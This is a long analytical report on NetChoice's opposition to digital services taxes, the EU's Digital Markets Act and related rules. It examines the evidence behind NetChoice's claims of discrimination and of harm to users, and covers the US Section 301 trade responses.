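# NetChoice's positions on EU and international digital regulation

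## NetChoice, the foreign rules it opposes and the American trade tools

NetChoice is an American trade association for internet companies, based in Washington, D.C. It is known mainly for suing US states over laws that restrict what minors can see and do online. It also campaigns against foreign technology rules, most of them European: taxes on digital companies' revenue, two 2022 EU laws on online platforms (the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act), and the EU's 2024 AI Act. NetChoice argues that such rules discriminate against American companies and make online services worse for users. It usually makes that argument to the US government, which can respond to foreign rules with tariffs.

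### The association and its members

NetChoice's mission, according to its *About Us* page, is "to make the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression". The group began as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. NetChoice (2024) said in a declaration for a Texas court case that it had been active for more than two decades. Early on it joined a Supreme Court brief against Michigan's ban on wine shipments from other states, and later it sued six states over sales taxes on out-of-state sellers. It therefore objected to governments burdening sellers from elsewhere well before its dispute with Europe.

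NetChoice is a trade association that works for the companies that fund it. In a complaint against Nebraska's attorney general, NetChoice (2026) named YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Reddit, Snap, Nextdoor and the blogging site Dreamwidth among its members. The 2024 declaration gave a longer list that included Amazon, Google, Netflix, Airbnb, eBay, Etsy and Expedia. Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback* noted in December 2025 that Apple is not a member. Microsoft and Booking were not on the 2024 list.

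NetChoice is defending its largest members' financial interests when it opposes digital services taxes and the EU's Digital Markets Act. Three of the seven companies that the EU regulates as "gatekeepers" under the Act are NetChoice members or own one: Alphabet (the parent of Google and YouTube), Amazon and Meta. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, may be a fourth. The Nebraska complaint gives only the name "TikTok", which could mean ByteDance's business or the separate, majority American-owned joint venture that now exists for TikTok in the United States. Governments rarely publish who pays digital services taxes, but the taxed services are largely the ones that Google, Meta and Amazon sell, and Google and Amazon have passed the cost on to advertisers and sellers in several countries.

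NetChoice puts most of its effort into domestic issues rather than foreign regulation. In mid-November 2026, the website menu on the page for *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) listed 27 court cases, all against a state, a state official or the city of Chicago. None of the menu's ten issue areas was trade or Europe. NetChoice (2025) counted ten new lawsuits and four permanent injunctions for that year, along with some defeats on appeal. In November 2026 alone, the group sued over New York's law on warning labels for social media, New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*) and a Vermont law on the design of services that minors use.

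NetChoice's foreign work consists of policy briefs, commentary and filings with American agencies. In NetChoice's press release for its brief on the Digital Markets Act, the author called it "a warning to U.S. lawmakers". When the EU proposed a law on space activities, NetChoice sent its objections to the US Office of Space Commerce. Other American lobby groups deal with Brussels directly. CCIA Europe (2025), an arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), answered the European Commission's questionnaire for its review of the Digital Markets Act. LobbyFacts' *ITI* page shows that the Information Technology Industry Council has been on the EU's register of lobbyists since 2015. NetChoice has no visible counterpart to either. Its staff page lists no post for Europe or trade, and there is no public sign of a European office or of filings with the Commission, though either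 could exist.

NetChoice also spends little on lobbying in Washington. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts its reported federal lobbying at $60,000 for April to June 2026, compared with nearly $6 million for Meta and $5.3 million for Alphabet. Those figures cover lobbying on every subject and exclude lawsuits. Still, NetChoice's largest members do not depend on it to reach trade officials.

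### Four kinds of rule

A digital services tax (DST) is a tax on the revenue, rather than the profit, that large companies earn in one country from services such as online advertising and marketplaces. Governments adopted it because ordinary corporate tax applies where a company books its profit, and a platform can earn a lot from users in a country where it books little profit. The tax usually applies only to companies that exceed two revenue thresholds, one worldwide and one within the country. Britain's DST, which began in April 2020, taxed revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces at 2%. It covered groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users.

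A DST applies to revenue rather than profit, so a 3% rate costs a company with a 10% profit margin almost a third of its profit. A company that makes a loss still owes the tax unless the law has an exception for low margins, as Britain's does. American states have tried similar taxes. NetChoice's *Litigation Center* page reports a Maryland Tax Court ruling that struck down the state's tax on digital advertising revenue, and a NetChoice suit against a digital advertising tax in Illinois.

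The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that sets duties in advance for the largest platforms, so the Commission does not have to prove harm case by case. Under Article 3, a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets financial and user thresholds. It must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store or social network, in at least three member states. The service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and must have reached those numbers in each of the last three years to count as entrenched. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller company after a market investigation.

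A company can meet the DMA's financial test through either its EU turnover or its market value. *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that ByteDance became a gatekeeper on its market value although its EU turnover was below the threshold. Summaries of the DMA often join the two figures with "and" instead of "or", and some still give the lower amounts from the Commission's 2020 draft (€6.5 billion and €65 billion).

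The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* sets out what gatekeepers must do. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' or combine a user's personal data across services without consent. They must let users remove pre-installed apps and install other app stores, let businesses steer customers to offers outside the platform, and make their messaging services work with competing ones. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

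The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content, transparency and risk, and applies to far more companies. Nearly every service that carries or stores other people's content in the EU has some duties under it, though small firms are exempt from most of them. Platforms must accept reports of illegal content, act on them, explain removals and hear appeals. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as election manipulation or harm to children, and pay for independent audits. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

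The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and applies to any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by makers of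 general-purpose models.

All three EU laws tie their largest fines to worldwide sales. For a company with €200 billion in sales, the DMA's basic maximum fine is €20 billion, even if most of those sales are in America. This is one reason American critics call the laws extraterritorial. That complaint is separate from the charge of discrimination, since the same formula applies to European companies with sales abroad.

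### Section 301 and the February 2025 memorandum

The American tool that matters most here is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate an unfair foreign trade practice and to answer it with tariffs or other measures. Under the statute a case runs as follows:

1. USTR opens an investigation, either on its own initiative or on a petition. A company or trade group can file one, and USTR then has 45 days to accept or reject it.
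2. USTR asks the foreign government for consultations. If the case turns on a trade agreement and talks fail, USTR must use that agreement's own procedure for disputes.
3. USTR gathers evidence and determines whether the practice is actionable. It normally has 12 months from the opening of the case, and up to 18 if a trade agreement is involved.
4. If the practice is actionable, USTR proposes a response, typically a list of goods and a tariff rate, and takes comments on it from the public.
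5. USTR puts the measure into force within 30 days of its decision to act, though it can delay by up to 180 days, for example if talks are making progress. The measure lapses after four years unless an industry that benefits asks to keep it.

The tariffs can apply to any goods from the targeted country. A dispute about search engines can therefore lead to tariffs on food or clothing, whose makers were not involved.

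NetChoice takes part in US trade cases by submitting comments. It filed in support of the case USTR opened on Brazil in July 2025, objecting to Brazil's content rules, taxes and AI proposals, and to a planned law similar to the DMA.

President Trump applied these trade tools to foreign digital rules on 21 February 2025 in *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines*, a memorandum to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, USTR and his senior trade adviser. It commits the administration to respond, with tariffs and other measures, whenever the burden a foreign government's taxes, fines or regulations place on American companies is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to" shift large sums or intellectual property to that government or its favoured firms.

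The memorandum imposed no tariff. Trump told USTR to decide whether to renew the Section 301 investigations from his first term into the DSTs of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. USTR also had to decide whether to open new ones, with Canada named as a particular target for consideration. He told the three agencies to list foreign regulations that hurt American companies, and to examine whether European or British policies push those companies to restrict speech. The Treasury had to consider section 891 of the tax code, which allows a president to double US taxes on the citizens and companies of a country with discriminatory taxes. The text does not name the DMA or the DSA, but its description of burdensome rules on digital services clearly fits them.

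A less noticed order, which may matter most to a group like NetChoice, required USTR to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign taxes and rules that "disproportionately harm" them.

CCIA (2026) welcomed the inclusion of DSTs and "asymmetric platform regulation" in USTR's 2026 annual report on trade barriers. That spring, the Consumer Choice Center (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to USTR in support of its stated intention to bring more Section 301 cases over DSTs.

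### Three meanings of discrimination

A single sentence of NetChoice's Brazil filing refers to "discriminatory barriers", "discriminatory taxation schemes" and rules that "disproportionately target U.S. firms". These phrases mix up three claims: that a rule singles out American firms by name or nationality, that it falls mostly on them, and that its makers meant to hurt them. Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

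Whether a rule singles out American firms is the easiest point to check, because the answer is in the text. Such a rule would specify a nationality, list companies, or set a condition that only a foreign company can meet. The DMA, the DSA, the AI Act and a British-style DST do none of these; they apply based on size, activity or risk. Enforcement of a neutral rule can still be unequal, but showing that requires two companies that did much the same thing and were treated differently.

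Heiber (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the DMA as "de facto discrimination", meaning that it falls mostly on American firms. The German Marshall Fund cites a count by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, in which five of seven gatekeepers under the DMA were American, as were 14 of the 24 very large platforms and search engines under the DSA.

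Those counts show that the burden is uneven, but not that it is unfair, because American companies would dominate almost any list of the world's largest platforms. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services has a more useful test, which treats formally identical rules as unequal if they shift the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. To meet that test, NetChoice would have to point to a European company that offers a comparable service, escapes the rule and gains as a result. Its case would be stronger if it also showed that the threshold is poorly connected to the rule's stated aim. Heiber's claim that major EU companies stay outside the DMA is the right kind of argument, but its strength depends on which companies those are and whether they resemble the gatekeepers.

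Intent is the hardest to prove. The evidence would be in drafts, amendments and what officials said while writing the rule. CSIS quotes Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, as saying that the "biggest problems" were the five American gatekeepers, and adds that many others denied targeting American companies. Schwab's remark deserves some weight given his role, but it also fits a legislator who wanted to restrain the biggest platforms and knew they were American. Proof that the drafters moved a threshold to spare a particular European company would be much stronger evidence. The February 2025 memorandum says that foreign officials "openly admit" that DSTs are designed to plunder American companies, but it quotes none of them.

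In a Section 301 case, NetChoice does not need to distinguish between the three senses of discrimination. USTR may act against a practice that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. Under the statute, a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international obligation, so long as it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". The memorandum's standard is looser still, since "disproportionate" is enough by itself. A tax or a platform law could therefore lead to American tariffs even if nobody showed that it discriminates in any of the three senses.

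## Digital services taxes: France in 2019 and the European Union in 2025

NetChoice has issued two statements on European digital services taxes, one praising President Trump for opposing France's tax and the other crediting him with stopping an EU-wide one. France still collects its tax at the original rate, and EU leaders took up the EU-wide tax again in November 2026.

### The French tax and the tariffs that never took effect

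France enacted its digital services tax in July 2019 and backdated it to that January. The 3% tax applies to groups that earn more than €750 million worldwide from the taxed services and more than €25 million from them in France. Those services are online marketplaces and similar intermediaries, targeted online advertising, and the sale of user data for advertising.

Suppose a company has €100 million of taxable revenue and a 15% profit margin. It earns €15 million and owes €3 million in tax, a fifth of its profit. With a 5% margin, it would owe the same €3 million out of a €5 million profit. Taking a larger share of profit from companies with lower margins is a defect of the tax, but a French company with the same margin would lose the same share.

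NetChoice objected that the French tax discriminated against American companies. Its statement is undated but fits July 2019, when USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into the tax. In it, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the tax "a clear and targeted attempt by Macron" to take revenue that American innovations had generated. He argued that the discrimination was "obviously intentional" because the tax "ignores advertising by newspapers and television" and applies only to large online businesses, most of them American.

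Szabo was right about what the tax covers, and his argument is stronger than a simple count of American companies. Newspapers and broadcasters, many of them French, compete with Google and Meta for advertising in France, so taxing only the platforms could move business towards French companies. But Szabo left out the other taxes that both groups pay. A French newspaper owes French corporate tax on its profit, while an American platform may book much of its profit from French advertising in Ireland. France also has a separate levy on broadcasters' advertising revenue, which helps finance film and television production. To show that French media have an overall tax advantage, NetChoice would have to compare the total tax each group pays. The exemption for newspapers is also weak evidence that France intended to favour its own companies, since a government worried about profits booked abroad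 would have left newspapers out anyway.

USTR had better evidence of intent. When it found in December 2019 that the tax was discriminatory, it cited French officials who had called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. It also objected to the choice of services taxed and the thresholds. Most of the companies likely to pay were American, but at least one, the advertising business Criteo, was French.

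USTR first proposed duties of up to 100% on French goods such as champagne and cheese. It settled on 25% in July 2020 and immediately paused the duty to allow negotiations, according to a House Republican summary of the February 2025 White House memorandum.

By then USTR had opened a second round of cases. The Internet Association's *Statement In Support Of USTR Initiating Section 301 Investigations* lists ten targets: Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU, India, Indonesia, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. In January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, USTR found that six of them (Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom) had discriminatory taxes. In June, under President Biden, it announced tariffs on their goods but suspended those too. That October more than 135 countries agreed on a plan for taxing multinationals, and USTR said it would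 end the cases. Importers never paid any of these tariffs.

The French rate is still 3%. In October 2026 the National Assembly's finance committee voted to raise it to 15%, against the advice of its budget rapporteur. *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %* (Erculisse, 2026) reported that this would have raised annual receipts from about €890 million to nearly €4 billion. At 15%, the company in the example above would have owed its entire profit. The full chamber rejected the increase on 27 October (Musset, 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*).

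### Who pays, and whether that is discrimination

The most specific recent figures come from opponents of the taxes. In June 2026 Americans for Tax Reform, a Washington group that campaigns against tax increases, launched a coalition letter urging the Treasury secretary and USTR to take "decisive action". The coalition relied on a study by the economist Sinclair Davidson. According to the study, 64% of the companies liable for the tax in Spain are American. In Turkey, 69% of liable companies are American and none are Turkish. In the United Kingdom, five companies, all American, paid more than 90% of the tax in its first year.

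Americans for Tax Reform describes the taxes as aimed "almost exclusively" at American firms, but about a third of the companies liable in Spain and Turkey are not American. The British number is a share of revenue rather than of companies. If five American companies had 90% of the British market for the taxed services, they would pay about 90% of even a neutral tax on revenue.

Turkey looks like the strongest of the three cases. Its tax also has a worldwide threshold of €750 million. If that threshold exempts a Turkish marketplace such as Hepsiburada but not Amazon, the Turkish company gains an advantage over a direct competitor, which is what matters under the World Trade Organization's test. Establishing this would require comparing the revenues and services of particular companies, because the percentages alone are not enough.

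Governments reply that their thresholds name no nationality, which does not answer the claim about the taxes' effect. A stronger defence is that the taxes fill a gap in international tax rules. In DW's *Canada axes digital tax to ease Trump trade tensions* (2025), Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, said that local companies pay tax where they are established, while large American ones can avoid it through deals with countries such as Ireland and Luxembourg. Without an international agreement, he said, governments "have taken this in their own hands".

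The October 2021 plan was supposed to be that agreement. Its first part would have let countries where the largest multinationals have customers tax some of those companies' profits, and governments would have dropped their DSTs in return. Talks on that part stalled, and Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on his first day back in office. That withdrawal makes it harder for the United States to object when other countries act alone.

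Still, a DST is a crude way to close the gap, because it applies whether or not a company has avoided tax. A platform that already pays full French corporate tax on its French profits also owes the DST, while a drug company that shifts its profits to Ireland does not. This argument would be stronger than Szabo's, and NetChoice could make it without proving anything about Macron's motives.

Companies that owe the tax may pass its cost on to their customers. The coalition says Amazon and Google each raised charges in Britain by 2% and cited the tax. *Ignoring the Warning Signs* (Geist 2025) notes that Google added a 2.5% fee for Canadian advertisers before Canada had collected anything. Americans for Tax Reform also cites French modelling in which users bore about 90% of the burden, and calls foreign DSTs a tax on American small businesses and families. But the sellers and advertisers who pay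 these fees are mostly British and Canadian. And if the 90% figure is roughly right, American companies bear far less than the $2.96 billion a year that the group says they pay in DSTs.

### The EU tax that went away and came back

In the second statement, also undated, NetChoice announced that the EU had dropped its plans for a digital tax "today" and credited Trump's "consistent leadership on the issue". Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, called this "another crucial win for the digital economy".

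The events fit mid-July 2025. The European Commission was preparing its proposal for the EU's 2028–2034 budget and had considered a digital levy as one of several new sources of revenue. Press reports on 11 July said it had dropped the idea, and the budget proposal it published on 16 July contained no such tax. The Commission had not formally proposed a digital services tax since 2018.

The Commission's reasons remain unclear. The timing supports NetChoice's account, because the EU was negotiating with Washington to avoid higher tariffs and a new tax on American technology companies could have wrecked the talks. The two sides reached a deal at Turnberry in Scotland later that month.

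But the levy would have been in trouble even without Trump. Kitson (2026) points out in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* that a new EU tax needs the agreement of every member state, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands remain reluctant. Member states never agreed on the 2018 plan, which the Commission shelved in favour of international talks. In July 2021, with Biden in office, the Commission put another digital levy on hold. American pressure probably helped to keep the tax out of the 2025 proposal, but the tax might well have failed anyway.

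Hedger also called the reversal "a clear recognition that such measures stifle innovation". This is hard to reconcile with the credit to Trump, because a government that drops a tax to avoid tariffs has not necessarily changed its mind about the tax. The Commission also proposed a different levy, known as CORE, on the revenue of large companies in all industries, which American technology companies would presumably have had to pay. The decision did not affect national taxes. France, Italy and Spain continued to charge 3% and the United Kingdom 2%, and the Commission has no power to trade away member states' taxes.

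The win lasted sixteen months, until 21 November 2026, when António Costa, the president of the European Council, replaced CORE with a 3% digital tax in his compromise proposal for the same budget. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and more than €50 million in digital revenue in the EU. It would raise about €5.9 billion a year for the EU budget, on top of what the national taxes bring in.

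CCIA Europe also called this tax "discriminatory" and warned that it would hit many European companies, including retailers and media groups that depend on advertising. The warning weakens both the charge of discrimination and Szabo's contrast between American platforms and European media, because the tax favours European competitors less if more of them have to pay it.

After the leaders' summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). The tax needs unanimous support, however, and on 2 December Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reported that Ireland had vowed to oppose it.

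### Canada's repeal and the threat of 100% tariffs

American pressure had a much clearer effect in Canada. The tax there would have taken 3% of large digital companies' Canadian revenue above C$20 million a year, backdated to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump called it a "direct and blatant attack" on the United States and halted trade talks. Two days later Canada announced it would rescind the tax. The Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) states that the aim was to support those talks.

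Canada's Parliament completed the repeal of its digital services tax in March 2026, according to NFTC's *Canada’s DST Repeal Should Be An Inflection Point and Global Signal* (2026). Martens thought the retreat was sensible because a trade conflict would have cost Canada far more than the tax could raise. Canadian campaigners at OpenMedia objected in *Canada cannot afford to concede more to foreign tech giants* that the retreat gave foreign technology companies an immediate $2.5 billion windfall.

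Trump made a broader threat on 26 June 2026, a day after the EU gave final approval to the Turnberry deal. He promised a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a DST on American companies. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that the deal caps most tariffs on EU exports at 15%, but Trump wrote that the new tariff would override any trade deal. It was less clear whether he meant to punish existing taxes or only new ones. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying the tariff would follow immediately "if they proceed", which suggests new ones.

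Trump probably could not have carried out the threat immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency-powers law. He replaced them with tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows no more than 15% and only for 150 days. Section 301 has no such ceiling but requires an investigation first. Five months after the threat, France, Italy and Spain were still charging their taxes and EU leaders were negotiating a new one.

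### What NetChoice asked for

Both of NetChoice's statements praised Trump for something he had already done, and neither asked for tariffs. If the action it welcomed in 2019 was the Section 301 case, NetChoice was supporting a process that can end in tariffs, but it named no rate, list of goods or deadline. It appears to have said nothing publicly about Canada's repeal or the 100% tariff threat.

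There is no public sign that NetChoice filed comments with USTR on the French tax or in the second round of cases. Among other industry groups, CCIA (2021) testified and submitted comments "encouraging a strong response", and the Asia Internet Coalition (2020) sent USTR recommendations.

NetChoice joined more than 30 organisations in writing to the current trade representative, Jamieson Greer, about digital trade in general. According to NetChoice's summary, they urged him to prevent discrimination against American digital products and protect the flow of data across borders. NetChoice came closest to asking for action against a foreign tax in its 2025 filing supporting the Section 301 case on Brazil.

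## The Digital Markets Act: claims of discrimination and of harm to users

In 2023 NetChoice argued that the Digital Markets Act was protectionist because almost every company it covered was American. By 2026 its main arguments were that the law had made online services worse for Europeans and that Congress should not copy it.

### The 2023 letter to President Biden

On 6 September 2023 the European Commission designated the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Eight days later NetChoice (2023) and six other American technology groups complained to President Biden that five of the six gatekeepers were American and none were European. France's digital minister had predicted that the law would cover "around 15-20" companies, some of them European. The groups called this "subterfuge" and accused Europe of hindering American companies to help its own.

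They asked Biden to "demand an end to Europe's discriminatory regulation". They did not mention tariffs or Section 301, though they sent copies to the commerce secretary and the US Trade Representative.

The minister may have been wrong. The groups also quoted an executive at a European company who expected the DMA to cover a dozen EU companies even if the drafters raised the thresholds, which they later did. If others in the industry expected the same, protecting European companies was probably not why the drafters raised the thresholds.

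The groups also said it was "no accident" that China supported the DMA. Their only source was a sponsored article on Politico's website from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A company's advertising is poor evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. The DMA also covered a Chinese company, ByteDance, which was the only non-American gatekeeper at the time.

They also pointed out that Congress had declined to pass two similar bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act. But those bills had sponsors from both parties and would have restricted many of the same companies, so legislators can evidently want such rules without wanting to protect European industry.

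The Commission responds to the charge of discrimination by saying that the Act covers companies because of their size, regardless of nationality. It also left out some large American services in February 2024, when it accepted arguments from Apple and Microsoft that iMessage, Bing, the Edge browser and Microsoft's advertising service were not important gateways, although they met the user thresholds.

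In May 2024 the Commission designated a seventh gatekeeper, Booking.com, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam. Howell (2026), in *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, counts 23 regulated services across the seven companies. The think tank ITIF (2026), which counts five of the seven gatekeepers as American, says American companies' products make up nearly all of those services. Booking.com's parent company is also American, so six of the seven are American-owned. Booking.com's designation therefore does little to answer NetChoice's complaint about how many gatekeepers are American.

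NetChoice needs stronger evidence, in the form of a European rival that escapes the rules and gains as a result, and for a few months Booking came close to providing it. Google changed its hotel results in January 2024 to comply with the DMA, while Booking did not have to comply until that November. Javier Delgado argues in *DMA implementation sinks 30% of clicks and bookings on Google Hotel Ads* that Booking gained visibility at hotels' expense, but he concludes that the law was favouring two large American companies, Booking's parent and Expedia.

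Spotify, which is Swedish, is a better candidate. The DMA limits Apple's power to stop Spotify from advertising cheaper subscriptions in its iPhone app, and it imposes no duties on Spotify because it does not list music streaming as a core platform service. However, Apple Music is exempt for the same reason. Apple's duties come from its control of the App Store, and Spotify has nothing comparable. NetChoice and its allies named no European competitor in their letter.

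### Foreign copies and the warning to Congress

In December 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on foreign antitrust laws. In *Congress Must Resist Following Europe’s Failed, Anti-American Antitrust Policymaking*, NetChoice's director of government affairs, Zach Lilly, said the EU had given other countries "a blueprint for similar assaults" on American business. He complained that some American politicians were trying to import the same policies, and he urged lawmakers to reject them. NetChoice also sent the subcommittee a comment criticising American proposals that resemble the European law.

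The National Taxpayers Union (2026) lists Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom as countries that have adopted or are considering laws inspired by the DMA. Japan has also passed a law on smartphone software that restricts Apple and Google. These laws differ. Britain's regulator, for example, writes separate rules for each company it designates.

Lilly named none of these countries. NetChoice objected to Brazil's planned law in its 2025 trade filing, but it appears to have made no public comment on the rules in South Korea, Japan or Britain. Such laws may be spreading because each government is protecting its own companies, as the National Taxpayers Union suggests, or because many governments have the same worry about a few very large platforms. NetChoice would need to look at who benefits in each country to determine which explanation is right.

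### Slower searches and missing map links

NetChoice made its fullest case about harm to users in *Through The Regulatory Fog*, a 2026 policy brief by Tyler Fields, a government affairs associate. According to the brief, two-thirds of Europeans who search online several times a day say their searches now take longer.

NetChoice's two-thirds figure comes from a survey of 5,000 consumers in 20 EU countries, which another lobby group, CCIA Europe, commissioned from the Nextrade Group. CCIA Europe's summary, *Most Europeans Find Online Experience Worse Under DMA, Consumer Survey Reveals* (2025), reports that 61% of frequent searchers spend "up to 50%" more time on searches, which could include increases as small as 5%. NetChoice's figure may include people who reported an increase of more than 50%.

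The survey asked people in 2025 to compare their searches with those from before early 2024, which few would remember precisely. Google also changed its results for other reasons in that period. Without a similar survey outside the EU, Nextrade could not separate the effect of the DMA from that of changes that annoyed users everywhere.

*What About Us?* (ECIPE, 2025), published by a Brussels think tank critical of the DMA, reports a lower figure from a second survey. Of the 3,500 people Ipsos polled in July 2025, 39% said they needed more steps for tasks that had once been simple. But 55% favoured strong rules for digital platforms even if these delayed new features, a finding that NetChoice does not mention.

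NetChoice's complaint about Google Maps has better support. In January 2024 Google removed the clickable map and the link to Google Maps from EU users' search results, so people who had been able to click on a map had to look for one. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compared 25 EU countries with 27 others in the year before and the year after the change. EU searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% relative to the other countries.

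Most of those people went back to Google. Pape and Rossi, who had funding from France's national research agency, found no significant change in total visits to Google Maps and no reliable gain for its competitors. The change made searching more awkward and did almost nothing for competition, at least in its first year.

NetChoice doesn't mention that the maps remained clickable on phones during 2024, so the extra clicks affected people on desktop computers. It also doesn't mention that Google chose how to comply. Pape and Rossi point out that Google could have displayed other map services beside its own or let users pick one. They think regulators should do more to make alternatives visible, whereas NetChoice treats the lost link as a reason to oppose the law.

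### The 30% fall in clicks

In the brief, NetChoice writes that "research showed an alarming 30% decrease in clicks in EU markets" within three months and that such a drop means lost revenue for "any businesses". NetChoice's press release limits the figure to hotels, which is still too broad.

The number comes from Mirai, a company that helps hotels sell rooms directly. Javier Delgado compared clicks on Google Hotel Ads for 3,450 hotels from 1 January to 22 April 2024. These ads are one of several ways for a hotel to appear on Google. Clicks fell by 30% in EU markets relative to markets without the DMA. Bookings through the hotels' own sites fell by as much as 36%. Delgado had no data on restaurants, shops or the small grocers that NetChoice says have suffered most.

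A later Mirai analysis, Pablo Delgado's *DMA impact on hotels*, also looked at the other ways customers reach a hotel's website. It covered more than 3,000 properties for eight months before and after the change. The share of bookings that came through Google's hotel service fell 4.5 percentage points, from 13.4% to 8.9%. Hotels recovered 2.0 points through ordinary search results, 1.5 through paid traffic and 0.2 through other comparison sites, leaving a net loss of 0.8 points.

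Adding up changes in shares is a rough way to estimate lost bookings, and some of the replacement traffic cost hotels money. Delgado also thinks travel agents such as Booking picked up much of what the hotels lost, which means higher commissions. Still, the company that produced the 30% figure went on to conclude that the overall effect "does not seem like a huge impact". NetChoice used the 30% figure two years later without the correction.

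NetChoice also cites "one test" in which hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic. This is probably Google's own experiment in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Google announced in *An update on our compliance with the DMA* that it would temporarily remove some hotel features to see the effect of meeting critics' demands for plainer results. The experiment may be useful evidence against making results even plainer, but it did not test the results page that most Europeans were using.

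### Which law delayed which feature

NetChoice blames the DMA for delays to AI products from Meta, Apple and Google. The explanation fits Apple's products fairly well, but not Meta's, and the evidence on Google's is unclear.

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back iPhone-to-Mac screen mirroring and a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the DMA. The law requires Apple to let other companies' products work with features of the iPhone's software. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Europeans could already use it on Macs, whose operating system the DMA does not regulate, and that difference supports Apple's explanation.

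Apple also said the DMA delayed Live Translation on AirPods, because it had to prepare the feature to work with other brands' earbuds. Americans got it in September 2025 and Europeans in December. The three-month wait was a real loss for European users, but NetChoice should have weighed it against the benefit to people who own other earbuds.

Meta's main delay arose from a dispute over the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, rather than the DMA. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to stop plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. The privacy law had applied for almost six years before the DMA's main duties did.

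It is less clear whether the DMA delayed Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above search results. Google launched them only in the United States in May 2024, though NetChoice says that the launch was global and that Europeans waited until March 2025. The first European countries to get them included Switzerland, where the DMA does not apply, but not France, where it does. Google's *The Digital Markets Act* blames "regulatory burdens and uncertainty" for delays of up to a year to the company's latest AI features, but does not connect AI Overviews with any particular duty.

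### Thresholds, security and economic output

The DMA has no market-share threshold, but NetChoice's press release criticises the law's "fixed market-share and revenue thresholds". NetChoice may have confused market share with market value, which the law does use. The brief correctly refers to revenue and users.

The underlying complaint accurately describes the Act. The Commission does not have to prove harm in each case, so the same rules will cover some convenient features as well as harmful ones. Supporters accept that risk because ordinary antitrust cases can take most of a decade.

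NetChoice warns that connecting different messaging services could force companies to decrypt messages and re-encrypt them in transit. The DMA rules out the weakest designs by requiring gatekeepers to preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption, that they offer their own users. NetChoice has a stronger argument when it repeats Meta engineers' point that a company cannot control what happens to a message inside someone else's app.

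The brief's broadest claim is that the EU's economy was over 10% larger than America's fifteen years ago and is now over 20% smaller. This comparison is almost no evidence of the DMA's effects. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes that the law's substantial effects began only in March 2024, when most of those fifteen years had passed. Comparisons in dollars also depend on the exchange rate, and an earlier EU total might include Britain. NetChoice could reasonably argue that the DMA will slow growth from now on, but it would need evidence from the companies and services the law affects.

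### The Commission's review and its critics

The European Commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion from NetChoice. Its *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) credits the law with new opportunities for businesses and developers and more control for users. The Commission has a stake in this conclusion, since it proposed and enforces the DMA.

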